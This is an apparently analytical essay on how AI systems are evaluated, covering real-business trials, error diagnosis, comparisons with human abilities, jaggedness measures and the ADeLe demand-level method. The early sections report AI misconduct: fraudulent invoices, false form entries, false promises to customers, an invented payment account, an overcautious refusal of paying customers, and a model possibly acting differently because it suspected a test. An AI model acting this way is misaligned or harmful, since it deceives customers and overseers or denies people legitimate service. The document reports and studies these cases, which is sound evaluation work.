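Models have done worse at starting a business from nothing. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes a 24-hour trial in which the model took over a working phone app with 61 users. It made legitimate improvements to the code, spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers, and finished with 66 users and no new revenue. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a later trial in which seven models each had $300 and 72 hours, and none earned anything. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work it had not done, and the experimenters cancelled the invoices. Almost every model chose to spend most of its time asleep, one for more than 40 hours in a row.

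Andon Labs' Make Me a Million-Bench (MMM-Bench) is the most careful of these trials. Three leading models each started five businesses on November 30, 2026, with $1,000 per business and 77 hours to make a profit, and all fifteen businesses made a loss. Each business had a bank account, a debit card, a website and email. The businesses could not send unsolicited messages, and they had to offer easy refunds, deliver within 24 hours, and sell a product that customers could not get by asking a chatbot (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

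| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra spent only $65 per business on advertising and would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. It read the 24-hour rule so literally that it turned away paying customers. Fable sold permit reports to builders and printed funeral programmes, but its advertising cost more than its sales brought in. Neon needed the least human help, but it twice entered false birth dates on forms and promised customers things it did not have.

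### Why profit is a poor score here

A model that did nothing would have lost nothing and won MMM-Bench. Astra came first because it came closest to doing nothing. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), it calculated that inaction would be the most profitable course, and Andon Labs thinks this conclusion came more from pessimism than from data. Declining a bad venture is good economics, but the final balance doesn't show whether a model had a good reason for declining.

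The two differ in the forecast behind the decision and the evidence for it. Suppose a click on an advertisement costs $2 and a sale brings in $40 after the cost of the product (both figures are invented). Advertising then pays only if more than 5% of clicks lead to a sale. A model that predicted 2% would be right to stop if it had some basis for that figure. Astra's $65 would have bought about 30 clicks at that price. Even if 4% of visitors would normally buy, there is a 29% chance (0.96³⁰) that none of the first 30 does, so a failed trial of that size is weak grounds for giving up.

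Fable's losses are hard to interpret for the opposite reason. Its funeral business took in $338 from two sales and lost $503, so it must have spent about $841, or $420 to make each $169 sale. A founder might accept that for three days to learn what customers respond to, and then change the advertisement or close. Continuing at that rate would be a mistake. Seventy-seven hours is too short to tell whether Fable would have changed course, and few people could make a new company profitable by its fourth day either.

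Nobody has measured how people would do under the same rules. The only human figure Faisal gives for MMM-Bench is for advertising. Fable turned 1.7% of clicks into sales, while campaigns run by people typically convert about 4%. Fable's eleven sales imply roughly 650 clicks, which would have produced about 26 sales at the human rate, so bad luck probably doesn't explain the gap. But the 4% presumably includes established, well-known shops, and a three-day-old website might convert fewer visitors whoever ran it.

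The older simulation had a human baseline, and Claude Opus 4 scored above it in May 2025. For Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000 a year. This is an estimate of what is possible, not a person's actual score, but it suggests that the best models earn much less than they could. Project Vend had no human shopkeeper for comparison, only Anthropic's view of what a competent one would have done.

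### Sorting the errors

The individual mistakes are more informative than the totals. Most fit one of five causes, and each cause has a corresponding change that should fix the mistake if the diagnosis is right.

| Cause | Example | Change that should remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Claudius sold metal cubes without checking their cost | Display the cost beside the price |
| Poor memory | The café's manager ordered far too many gloves | Supply a running list of past orders |
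| Eagerness to please | Claudius brought back discounts it had just abolished | Let the model set prices without talking to customers |
| Susceptibility to manipulation | Claudius accepted an unsupported claim about a staff vote | Require proof that a customer cannot supply |
| Bad judgement of demand | Claudius charged $3 for a drink that was free in the next fridge | Supply sales figures for similar cases |

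Eagerness to please and susceptibility to manipulation are easy to confuse. A model that gives a discount because a customer asked nicely is giving way despite having all the facts, whereas one that accepts a false story might be making a decision that would be sensible if the story were true. In the staff vote, an employee said that his whole part of the organisation had backed a colleague's suggested name for the AI chief executive. Claudius believed him and eventually announced that the colleague had won the job. Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training models to be helpful, which led Claudius to do business like "a friend who just wants to be nice".

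Some mistakes have more than one possible cause. Claudius could have brought back the discounts because it was eager to please or because it forgot the new policy, and only a record of the information it had at the time would settle which. Other mistakes fit none of the five. Claudius invented a payment account and told customers to send money to it. Astra was too cautious about a rule when it refused a customer it could have served in time. Fable may have placed small orders in the simulation partly because it suspected it was being tested.

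### What would count as a lack of economic reasoning

To isolate economic reasoning, a tester has to rule out other explanations for a bad answer. Suppose a pan costs the kitchenware chain $18. The chain sells 100 a week at $30 and would sell 130 at $27. Its weekly profit is $1,200 at $30 and would be $1,170 at $27, so it should keep the price at $30. The managers give the system all of these figures on one page, with no customer to please and nothing to remember. If the system still often cuts the price, across many products and wordings, it is reasoning badly.

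Now suppose the system gets 96% of such cases right (all figures here are invented). When the managers move the cost into an invoice from March, it still gets 93% right. When they also add a message from a loyal customer asking for $27, its accuracy drops to 61%. This system can do the economics but gives in to customers. The remedy would be to keep customers' messages away from whatever sets the prices, since more training in economics would not help.

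Passing the one-page test is not enough, because the question reveals that there is something to calculate. Claudius had no such prompt when a customer offered $100 for a $15 product. So the managers also need to test whether the system notices a relevant fact when nobody asks about it. They might mention in a routine report that the supermarket next door has begun giving away whisks, then see whether the system still orders its usual 200.

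The Coke Zero episode comes closest to this kind of evidence. Claudius was selling the drink for $3 beside a fridge where staff could get it free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. The customer had supplied the missing fact, so neither ignorance nor poor memory explains the decision, and a wish to please would have pushed Claudius towards changing it. The remaining explanation is that Claudius failed to draw the obvious conclusion about demand. But this is a single anecdote about a model from early 2025, and the shop's results later improved in a way that suggests missing information caused more of the losses than poor reasoning did.

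The fifteen losses are weaker evidence of poor economic reasoning in the models of late 2026 than they seem. Astra's pessimism is the best candidate for a reasoning failure, since Astra reportedly reached a firm conclusion about demand with little data. Andon Labs could test this by giving Astra the results of Fable's 650 clicks and asking for a new forecast. If Astra still concluded that doing nothing was best for a product with a clear margin over its advertising costs, lack of data could no longer explain its pessimism. The losses are much better evidence that none of the three models should run a new business alone with the chain's money.

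## Choosing a yardstick: human comparisons and their alternatives

Nobody knows how people would have done in Andon Labs' 77 hours, so we can't tell from the fifteen losses whether the models are worse than a person at starting a business. Any verdict on an AI system needs a yardstick, something to compare the system with, and a different yardstick can reverse the verdict. Suppose the kitchenware chain's system sets a good price in 60 out of 100 old cases, while ordinary adults average 40 and the chain's own buyers average 75. The system would be much better at pricing pans than ordinary adults but clearly worse than the buyers.

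### Schoolchildren and doctoral students

The most familiar yardstick is a stage of education. People say that a model is like a bright schoolchild, or that it has reached PhD level. Such labels work for humans because people learn skills in a fairly fixed order. A fifteen-year-old who can solve equations learned to add years earlier, and could describe what she had eaten for breakfast before that, so we can infer many of her abilities from her school year.

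Calling a model a bright schoolchild assumes that it learns in the same order as children, so that it can already do whatever younger children can and will next learn what older children learn. "PhD level" implies even more, because a doctorate takes years of work on one problem, and anyone who has finished one has presumably learned to recognise a dead end, ask for help and keep track of what they did last month.

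"PhD-level" usually refers to the difficulty of the questions. GPQA Diamond is a set of science questions reputed to be at that level, and specialists average about 70% on it. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) puts the best models at 85–88%. These scores are good evidence of how models do on hard science questions, but not of how they deal with dead ends or last month's work, which the test doesn't involve.

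The developmental order roughly holds within a single subject. GPT-4 Turbo's answers to economics questions got worse as the questions' grade level rose, and models in general make more mistakes on questions that people find harder. A school grade is therefore a fair label for a question's difficulty but a bad one for a whole system, because AI systems don't acquire different abilities in the order that children do.

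### Ten abilities borrowed from psychology

A more careful human yardstick measures several abilities separately. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with many conflicting uses, as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists based on about a century of test results.

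Researchers built the map using factor analysis. They give many tests to many people and look for groups of tests on which the same people do well. If people who are good at repeating digits backwards are also good at keeping a shopping list in mind, but less reliably good at naming capital cities, the two memory tests probably draw on a common ability. By repeating this across many sets of tests, researchers arrived at a layer of broad abilities, such as visual processing, with narrower ones beneath them.

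Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, gave each one 10 points, and specified tasks for the narrower abilities within it.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
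| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

No child has ever had the mix of scores in the right-hand column. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics, including calculus, and zero for storing new memories, which the tasks test by asking for things like a grocery list from an earlier conversation. That zero is the best argument for a human framework. Benchmarks tend to concentrate on what people find hard, so they rarely cover an ability that nearly every adult has, but a tester who works through the full range of human mental abilities has to check it. The scores are now out of date, but observers also suspected a memory problem when the café's AI manager kept ordering gloves in 2026.

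The total score is less useful than the separate ability scores. Hendrycks and colleagues grant that equal weights are only one option, and that a system with 90 points could still have amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the ordinary average because it lets strong abilities make up for weak ones. Other averages allow less of this. If a system scores 90% on one ability and 10% on another (invented figures), the arithmetic mean is 50%, the geometric mean (the square root of the product) is 30%, and the harmonic mean is 18%. The proposed measure combines a range of such averages. GPT-5 scores only about 24% on it, according to *Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, an online post about the proposal. The lower figure is the better guide for work that needs all ten abilities at once, as running a shop might, but it is too harsh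 for work that needs only two or three.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), divides the mind differently, into ten "faculties". Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine these eight. Neither mathematics nor speed is a faculty, though each supplies a tenth of the total in the older scheme. A fast system that is good at calculus would therefore look better under the older scheme.

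The main advance is in the human comparison. Burnell and colleagues want testers to give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have finished at least upper secondary school. The system's score on each faculty is the percentage of the sample it beats. The tasks should be private, varied in format and difficulty, and open to checks by an independent third party. So far this is a plan. The paper profiles only hypothetical systems and reports large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

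The percentiles will also need careful reading. Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample, but the half it beat would differ from one faculty to the next. Only about one person in a thousand (0.5¹⁰) would be above the median on all ten if the faculties were unrelated, and about one in eleven if every pair had a correlation of 0.5. A system that looked middling on every faculty would therefore be more consistent than most people.

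The two groups also disagree about tools. Hendrycks and colleagues warn of "capability contortions", in which a strength compensates for a weakness. For example, a developer can compensate for poor memory by putting months of records into the context window, or for unreliable recall by adding a search engine. They think this hides the weakness and fails once a job has built up weeks of history. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, because that is what people use, although they concede that a test of historical knowledge then measures skill at searching. A buyer should test the whole system, as Burnell and colleagues propose, but an afternoon's test will be too short to reveal the failures that Hendrycks and colleagues expect as a job's history builds up.

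### The jaggedness profile and index

Neither list comes with a measure of how uneven a profile is. Morris and colleagues propose one. They first convert the model's score on each task into a distance from the human average:

*z*′ᵢ = max(−*C*, min(*C*, (*x*ᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ))

Here *x*ᵢ is the model's score on task *i*, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of the human scores. *C* is a limit, for instance 3, so that a model 8 standard deviations above people counts as 3 above. Without a limit, one spectacular result would swamp the others, and a task that no person can do at all would give an infinite score. The clipped scores side by side form the *jaggedness profile*. The *jaggedness index* is their standard deviation:

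*J* = √[(1/*N*) Σ(*z*′ᵢ − *z̄*′)²]

*N* is the number of tasks and *z̄*′ is the model's average clipped score. The index is zero if the model is equally far from the human average on every task, whether above or below it.

In the worked example, humans average 6.24 in mathematics (standard deviation 3.5) and 64.2% on the visual puzzles (standard deviation 22.8).

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
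|---|---|---|
| Mathematics score (out of 15) | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| Mathematics *z*′ | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| Puzzle score | 41% | 75% |
| Puzzle *z*′ | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Average *z*′ | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index *J* | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, the index is half the gap between the scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a gap of 1.99 + 1.02 = 3.01, so its index is about 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro has a gap of 2.29 − 0.47 = 1.82, so its index is 0.91. Morris and colleagues read the fall as a sign that Gemini is becoming smoother, though they offer the figures only to illustrate the method. The example shows only that the newer model is less uneven between these two benchmarks. Adding a third task, such as a memory test, could raise or lower either index.

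Some of the fall was almost inevitable. A perfect score would give a *z*′ of (15 − 6.24)/3.5 = 2.50 in mathematics and (100 − 64.2)/22.8 = 1.57 on the puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already at 1.99 in mathematics, so most of the room for improvement was in the puzzles. A model that made no mistakes on either test would still have an index of 0.47, and that unevenness would come entirely from the human scores.

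The two human averages also come from different groups, since only the mathematics sample consists of experts. As an invented example, if ordinary adults averaged 1 out of 15 in mathematics, with a standard deviation of 1.5, both models would reach the limit of 3. Their indices would be 2.01 and 1.26 instead of 1.50 and 0.91, so Gemini would still be getting smoother.

The index is useful to a developer or regulator comparing successive models on the same tasks against the same human sample. It is little help in assigning work because it doesn't show which tasks a system does well. Morris and colleagues also hypothesize that very uneven systems may complement workers, while more even ones may replace them.

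### Whether a human test means the same thing for a machine

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluators should stop using psychological tests on AI and develop new ones, because psychologists validated the existing tests on people. They compare using human tests on AI to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had stopped working.

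The usual model of a test makes the argument precise. A person's score on item *i* is

*X*ᵢ = α*ᵢ* + λ*ᵢ*ξ + ε*ᵢ*,

where ξ is the person's level of the underlying trait, α*ᵢ* is the item's baseline score, λ*ᵢ* is how strongly the score depends on the trait, and ε*ᵢ* is noise. Psychologists estimate α*ᵢ* and λ*ᵢ* from people's answers. Scores from another group mean the same thing only if the test has *measurement invariance*: test-takers with the same level of the trait must have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to.

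Repeating a list of twenty numbers shows how this could fail. A person needs an excellent memory to do it, but a language model that still has the list in its context window only needs to copy it. A perfect score would therefore be weak evidence that the model will remember a supplier's terms next week.

Sühr and colleagues' examples mostly concern personality. Language models' answers to personality questionnaires do not correlate with one another the way people's do. Their average scores can still look human because many questionnaires score some items in reverse, so a model that always picks the same answer ends up near the middle, where people's averages also tend to be. This is a weaker objection to ability tests, because a model that always gives the same answer will fail an arithmetic test.

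Burnell and colleagues' framework answers part of the objection because it concerns what a system can accomplish, not how. "The system beats 70% of adults on these items" is true whether or not the system has anything like human attention. But a buyer also wants to predict how the system will do on other work, and evidence that a test predicts this for people doesn't show that it does for machines. That has to be checked on AI systems, which Burnell and colleagues say still needs to be done for their ten faculties.

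Contamination is a more familiar problem. Many human tests are public, so a model may have seen the questions in training, as can also happen with ordinary benchmarks. Using private questions largely avoids this. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest rephrasing questions or replacing them with similar ones.

A map of human abilities also leaves out what people cannot do. Some AI systems perceive their surroundings with lidar, which measures distance by laser, and language models take in text without seeing it. For text, Burnell and colleagues say the system should understand a passage at least as well as a person who reads it. Lidar has no human equivalent, and they leave abilities like it to future versions of the framework. This gap matters little to the kitchenware chain, since overlooking a strength usually does less harm than overlooking a weakness. A regulator looking for dangerous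 abilities should be more concerned.

### Which people to compare with

Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?* that employers hire specialists, not random people. An earlier Google DeepMind scheme similarly compares AI with skilled adults, calling a system "competent" if it reaches their 50th percentile and "expert" if it reaches their 90th. Burnell and colleagues prefer to compare AI with adults who have a secondary education. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult, but their standard is closer to an ideal, because full marks require mastery of all ten areas and few real graduates would achieve that. These choices are all defensible, but they give the same system different grades.

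Romero and colleagues complain that many human baselines come from whoever was easy to recruit, such as graduate students or online workers. They propose a single reference group for every test, the whole population of the world. Since nobody can test it, they estimate its results in stages. They collected text-only items with known human success rates from five sources, including international school tests and an open set of reasoning tests called ICAR. A language model rated how much each item demands of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge. Language models then estimated what share of humanity, *p*, would answer each item correctly, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting and language. Finally, they converted that share into a level of difficulty:

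*L* = −log*_B*(*p*)

If the base *B* is 10, an item that one person in 100 can solve is at level 2, and an item that one in 1,000 can solve is at level 3.

The original scales assumed a base of 10 throughout, but the estimated base was about 32 for volume (the amount of material an item involves), 5.1 for knowledge and 1 for comprehension. At those rates, about one person in 33,000 (32³) could manage level 3 in volume, compared with about one in 130 (5.1³) in knowledge. The comprehension levels barely differed in difficulty. A system at level 3 in both volume and knowledge would look even on the original scales but very uneven compared with people.

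The idea is sound, but the estimates are unreliable. To test them, Romero and colleagues had language models predict a whole group's success rates from those of a subgroup. On ICAR, the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 for reusing the subgroup's rates. On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, it was 12 to 16 points. The TIMSS predictions correlated with the true rates at roughly 0.5 to 0.7, while the subgroups' own rates correlated at about 0.83, so the language models seem to have made the estimates worse. These tests also cover only populations that somebody had already examined. There is no direct check on the extrapolation to all of humanity, and Romero and colleagues warn that the language models have Western biases.

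They answer the charge of arbitrariness by noting that the metre was also a convention and is useful because everyone shares it. This is a good defence of a common scale, which would make results from different benchmarks comparable. But an employer would still want to know how a system compares with the people who might otherwise get the job.

### Alternatives to tests of human abilities

Practical skills, such as writing, coding or handling complaints, mean more to a buyer than attention or working memory, and many benchmarks already measure these practical skills. But full lists of them are very long, and anyone who shortens one has to justify what they drop. The skills that matter also change as AI changes jobs.

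Records of actual use show which tasks people already give to AI. Policymakers can use them to see where the technology is having an effect, though only after the fact. They can also be a poor measure of ability. If the kitchenware chain's staff stopped using the system for letters because of one embarrassing draft, letters would disappear from the chain's records even if the system usually wrote them well.

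The OECD, an intergovernmental body that advises mostly wealthy countries, published its AI Capability Indicators in 2025. The OECD says more than 50 experts spent five years on them. The indicators cover nine areas, from language to robotics, and describe five levels in each area in plain words. The levels run from what is easiest for AI to what is hardest, which avoids assuming that machines develop like children. One example at level 2 for metacognition and critical thinking is doing a customer's weekly shopping on a limited budget, replacing unavailable products sensibly and asking only when in doubt.

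The experts put the best language models at level 3 for language and ChatGPT-4o at level 2 for social interaction. They had to split the rating for problem solving, because language models can take a problem in everyday words, which belongs to level 3, but were closer to level 1 in the kinds of problem they could handle. Even a scale designed for machines could not capture this uneven ability in a single level. The ratings are also old, since they describe models from the time of GPT-4, and the OECD acknowledges that there are often no adequate benchmarks for the advanced levels.

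The indicators are best suited to long-term planning. The OECD's *AI exposure measure* (2026) compares AI's current capability levels with those each occupation requires. The gap is smallest for routine information processing and administration, and largest for work involving contextual judgement, responsibility and understanding other people. This could help a ministry plan training for the next five to ten years, but it is too coarse to show whether a particular system can price a retailer's products.

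Research on animals offers habits for testing minds unlike our own. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) illustrates two opposite mistakes, underestimating an animal's abilities and overestimating them. Early experiments suggested that dogs could not keep track of a hidden object, because they failed to find a reward that someone had moved inside a container. But the container had distracted them, and later tests with other methods suggest that dogs do have the ability. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the 1900s, was responding to unconscious cues from his owner.

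Both mistakes have counterparts in AI. Language models process text in chunks that can hold several digits, and they do much better at sums with large numbers when testers reduce the effect of this chunking. Image classifiers that match people on ordinary photographs can fail after changes too small for a person to see, because they rely mostly on textures and other surface patterns. Testers can avoid both mistakes by listing the possible explanations for a result and varying the task until only one is left. The kitchenware chain did this when it moved the cost of a pan into an old invoice and then added a message from a loyal customer. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) recommends similar methods and stresses the value of reporting negative results.

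Comparisons with animals are less useful than these methods. *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) gave 13 language models text versions of nine laboratory tests for rats and mice without telling them the goal. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 86.7% of the time, compared with 78.9% for rodents. But Bugaud took the rodent figure from published studies that used other procedures, and counted each model's best result from three ways of displaying each test. In one maze, a mouse has to find a platform hidden under water, whereas the text map marked the platform with a symbol. Scores also depended heavily on the settings. One small model averaged 57% when it could see only its most recent step and 20% when it had to plan sixteen moves at a time.

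Psychology experiments can also test whether a model behaves like a person, which is a separate question. *CogGym* (2026) uses them to measure how well models simulate human thought, including its mistakes. The kitchenware chain would want a model that reproduces human mistakes to predict how customers will react to a price rise, but not to add up invoices.

Another option is to rate tasks by how much of each ability they demand, and use those ratings to predict an AI system's success on new tasks.

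| Yardstick | Question it can answer | Who needs the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of education | How hard are these questions, within one subject? | General readers |
| Map of human abilities | Which basic abilities are weak or missing? | Developers and researchers |
| Jaggedness index | Is the pattern of abilities becoming more like people's? | Developers and regulators |
| Practical skills | Can the system do this kind of work? | Buyers and users |
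| Actual use | What do people already use AI for? | Policymakers |
| OECD indicators | How far is AI from what an occupation requires? | Education and labour ministries |
| Methods from animal research | Why did the system succeed or fail? | Testers |
| Scales of task demands | Will the system succeed at a task nobody has tried? | Buyers with varied work |

### A rule for choosing

A buyer can compare the system with whoever or whatever would otherwise do the work, and should test both on the same cases. If nobody can list the cases in advance, the buyer also needs a measure of abilities or task demands. *Just aware enough* (2026) attributes a similar division to the AI researcher José Hernández-Orallo, who recommends testing specialised systems on tasks and general ones on abilities. But the work matters at least as much as the system. A general model that will only set prices needs a pricing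 test, and Burnell and colleagues themselves insist that cognitive tests are no substitute for trying a system on the work it will do.

In the kitchenware chain's main shops, buyers set the prices. They average 75 good prices out of 100, with a standard deviation of 6, so the system's score of 60 is 2.5 standard deviations below their average. Ordinary adults average 40, with a standard deviation of 10, so the system is 2 standard deviations above their average, but the chain wouldn't have ordinary adults set its prices. The chain's three smallest shops have no buyer and double what each item cost. On the same 100 cases, doubling gives a good price 45 times (these figures are also invented). The managers should not use the system to set prices in the main shops, but they have a reason to try it in the small ones.

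## Building an ability profile from the demands of tasks

The kitchenware managers have 100 old pricing cases, but they will also want the system to do jobs that nobody has tested it on, such as planning a clearance sale or answering a supplier who wants to be paid sooner. To predict how well it will do these jobs, they need to know how much of each ability a job requires and how much of it the system has. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to measure both on the same scales. *Nature* published a revised version under the same title in 2026, with further tests in the supplement. Lexin Zhou also led the 2024 study in which models failed on some of the items that people find easiest.

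The method is called ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". A rater first gives every test item a *demand level* on each of 18 dimensions, based on how much of that ability the item requires. The AI system then attempts the items. Its *ability profile* lists, for each dimension, the demand level at which it succeeds half the time.

### Rating the items

Each dimension has a rubric, a page of written instructions for rating items. Eleven of the dimensions are mental abilities:

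- attention
- verbal comprehension
- verbal expression
- learning and abstraction
- identifying relevant information
- critical thinking
- knowing what one does and doesn't know
- modelling other minds
- logical reasoning
- quantitative reasoning
- spatial reasoning

Five more are kinds of knowledge: everyday knowledge and the applied, formal, natural and social sciences. The last two are atypicality, which is how unusual an item is, and volume, which is how long it takes.

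A rubric describes levels from 0 to 5+, with three example items per level. Level 0 means the item does not need the ability. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 roughly follow the stages of education, from primary school to graduate study. In a well-known puzzle, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. This puzzle might be level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

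Zhou and colleagues wanted a level to mean the same thing on every dimension. As a rule of thumb, each step up should reduce the number of people who can solve an item about tenfold, so that a random group of 1,000 people would almost certainly include someone who could solve a level 3 item. Romero and colleagues later tried to recalibrate these scales because, by their estimates, a step raises difficulty much more on some dimensions than on others.

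The items came from 20 benchmarks, divided into 63 tasks, most of them from papers at the main AI conferences of 2024. The final set has 16,108 items and needs 289,944 ratings. People took 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 items on one rubric, so doing all the ratings by hand would have taken roughly 2,900 to 5,800 hours. Instead, GPT-4o rated the items. It received one rubric and one item at a time, reasoned step by step and ended with a whole number from 0 to 5.

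Five of the paper's authors checked a sample of 50 items per dimension. Three of them rated each item separately, and the group then discussed any large disagreements until they reached a consensus. To measure agreement, they used the index

*r* = 1 − *s*²/σ²,

where *s*² is the variance of the ratings that an item received and σ² is the variance that random ratings would have (2.92 for six equally likely levels). Researchers usually count 0.7 as good. The human raters averaged 0.83 with one another before their discussion, and GPT-4o averaged 0.86 with the consensus, with a low of 0.75 for knowledge of applied science.

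These figures are less impressive than they look, because two raters who always differed by exactly one level would still have *s*² = 0.5 and an index of 0.83 by the usual formula. GPT-4o's ratings are therefore reliable enough to separate easy items from hard ones, but not level 3 from level 4. Some differ from the human ratings by much more than one level. For example, GPT-4o gave a question about the results of fertilization a 4 for knowledge of applied science, and the human raters gave it a 0.

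### From success rates to an ability level

Most items demand several things at once. If a system fails an item that needs level 2 reasoning and level 5 chemistry, it probably failed because of the chemistry, and the failure should not count against its reasoning. So when Zhou and colleagues calculate the success rate at level 2 of reasoning, for example, they use only items on which no other dimension is rated above 2. They do this for each level, plot the success rates and fit a falling S-shaped curve.

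The system's ability on a dimension is the demand level at which its probability of success is 0.5, provided that no other demand dominates. For example, Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. It succeeds on about half the items at that level, on more than half at level 3 and on fewer at level 5. It therefore fails many items at or below level 4, even though its ability is above that level.

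Formally, the ability is the area under the curve from level 0 upwards. If the success rate at demand *d* is 1/(1 + e^(*k*(*d* − *m*))), where *m* is the 50% point and *k* is the steepness, the area is

(1/*k*) ln(1 + e^(*km*)).

With *k* = 1 and *m* = 4.3, the area is 4.31, so the two definitions nearly agree. They differ more for very weak systems. With *m* = 0.5, the area is 0.97, almost twice the 50% point. Zhou and colleagues prefer the area because it can never be negative.

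An ability level has an advantage over an average score because it doesn't depend on how many easy and hard items a test contains. Llama got 62% of the natural science items right. If someone repeated the 699 hardest items 500 times each, its average would fall below 40%, although the model had not changed. Its success rate at each demand level would stay the same, and so would its ability level of 4.3.

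The advantage is smaller for strong systems. To make every curve fall eventually, Zhou and colleagues add an imaginary data point at level 20, where they assume every system fails, and give it half of the total weight in the fit. A system whose success rate drops below 50% between levels 1 and 5 has real data on both sides of its ability level. If a system still succeeds more than half the time at level 5, its ability is extrapolated towards the imaginary point. Several published abilities are above 5, and differences between them deserve little trust.

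### Fixed scales and fitted scales

The S-shaped curve comes from item response theory, a standard way of analysing exams. In a common version, the probability that a test-taker gets an item right is

*P* = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))),

where θ is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the item separates strong test-takers from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. With *a* = 1, a test-taker one unit above the item's difficulty has a 73% chance, and one unit below it a 27% chance. A longer version adds a minimum success rate for items that people can guess.

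The analyst estimates the test-takers' abilities and the items' difficulties together from a table showing who got which items right, so an item counts as hard because these particular test-takers failed it. This works well for people because one year's fifteen-year-olds are much like the next year's, but AI models change faster. Nearly all the models of 2026 might correctly answer a question that half the models of 2024 got wrong, and adding the new models to the table would change the estimates for the old ones.

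The results of factor analysis also depend on the group tested. Zhou and colleagues give the example of two studies of language models, done a few months apart. One found three underlying abilities and the other found a single general one, most likely because the studies used different models.

ADeLe uses only a rubric to set an item's difficulty before anyone attempts it. It can therefore profile a system from that system's results alone, and the profile doesn't change when other systems are tested. Exam designers can get some of the same stability by repeating items in successive tests. But with ordinary item response theory, they can't estimate a new item's difficulty until someone has tried it, whereas GPT-4o can rate one in seconds. ADeLe's profiles depend on the accuracy of these ratings. If GPT-4o rates chemistry items two levels too high, every system will look better at chemistry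 than it is.

### Explaining a single failure

Zhou and colleagues give an example of a profile that covers four abilities. A system has levels (1, 2, 4, 2), and an item demands (0, 4, 1, 0). The system exceeds the demands on the first, third and fourth abilities but is two levels short on the second, so they predict that it will fail the item and can attribute the failure to the second ability.

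The comparison also suggests two ways to make success more likely. Raising the system's second ability from 2 to 4 would give it a 50% chance of success on that part of the task. Rewriting the task to demand only level 1 of that ability would raise the chance further, and a user can usually do that without the developer's help. For example, moving the cost of a pan from an old invoice to the same page as the question reduces the demand for attention and for identifying relevant information, without changing the arithmetic.

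Turning the four comparisons into one probability is harder. Putting each difference between ability and demand into the logistic formula with *a* = 1 gives chances of success of 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. Their arithmetic mean is 67% and their geometric mean is 52%. Neither average clearly predicts failure, because both let a surplus of one ability make up for a shortage of another, which is wrong if the item needs all four.

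Zhou and colleagues tested such averages on the whole set of items, using all 18 dimensions and allowing for guessing. A compromise between the two means was best at identifying the items a model would get right. But its probabilities were off by about 11 percentage points on average, so the formula is more useful for explaining a result than for estimating a risk.

### Features that change the score but not the ability

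An item can be easy or hard for reasons unrelated to the ability it is supposed to test. *Atypicality* is how unlikely it is that the item, or something like it, has appeared in textbooks, tests or websites. A model may answer a famous puzzle from memory, which makes its reasoning look better than it is. The rating is only GPT-4o's judgement of how unusual an item looks, and can't show whether a particular model saw the item in training.

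*Volume* increases with the logarithm of the time that a fully competent person would need. Suppose a system gets simple sums right 98% of the time. If one item contains ten of them and all ten answers must be right, the system will pass only 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). The item is harder than a single sum, but it requires no more skill at arithmetic.

*Unguessability*, the nineteenth number attached to each item, is the percentage chance of getting the item wrong by guessing. Unlike the other two features, it has no rubric, because it follows from the number of options. The question about how many hours of labour a pan workshop should use had four options, so its unguessability is 75. A system that knew the answers to 60% of such questions and guessed the rest would score about 70%.

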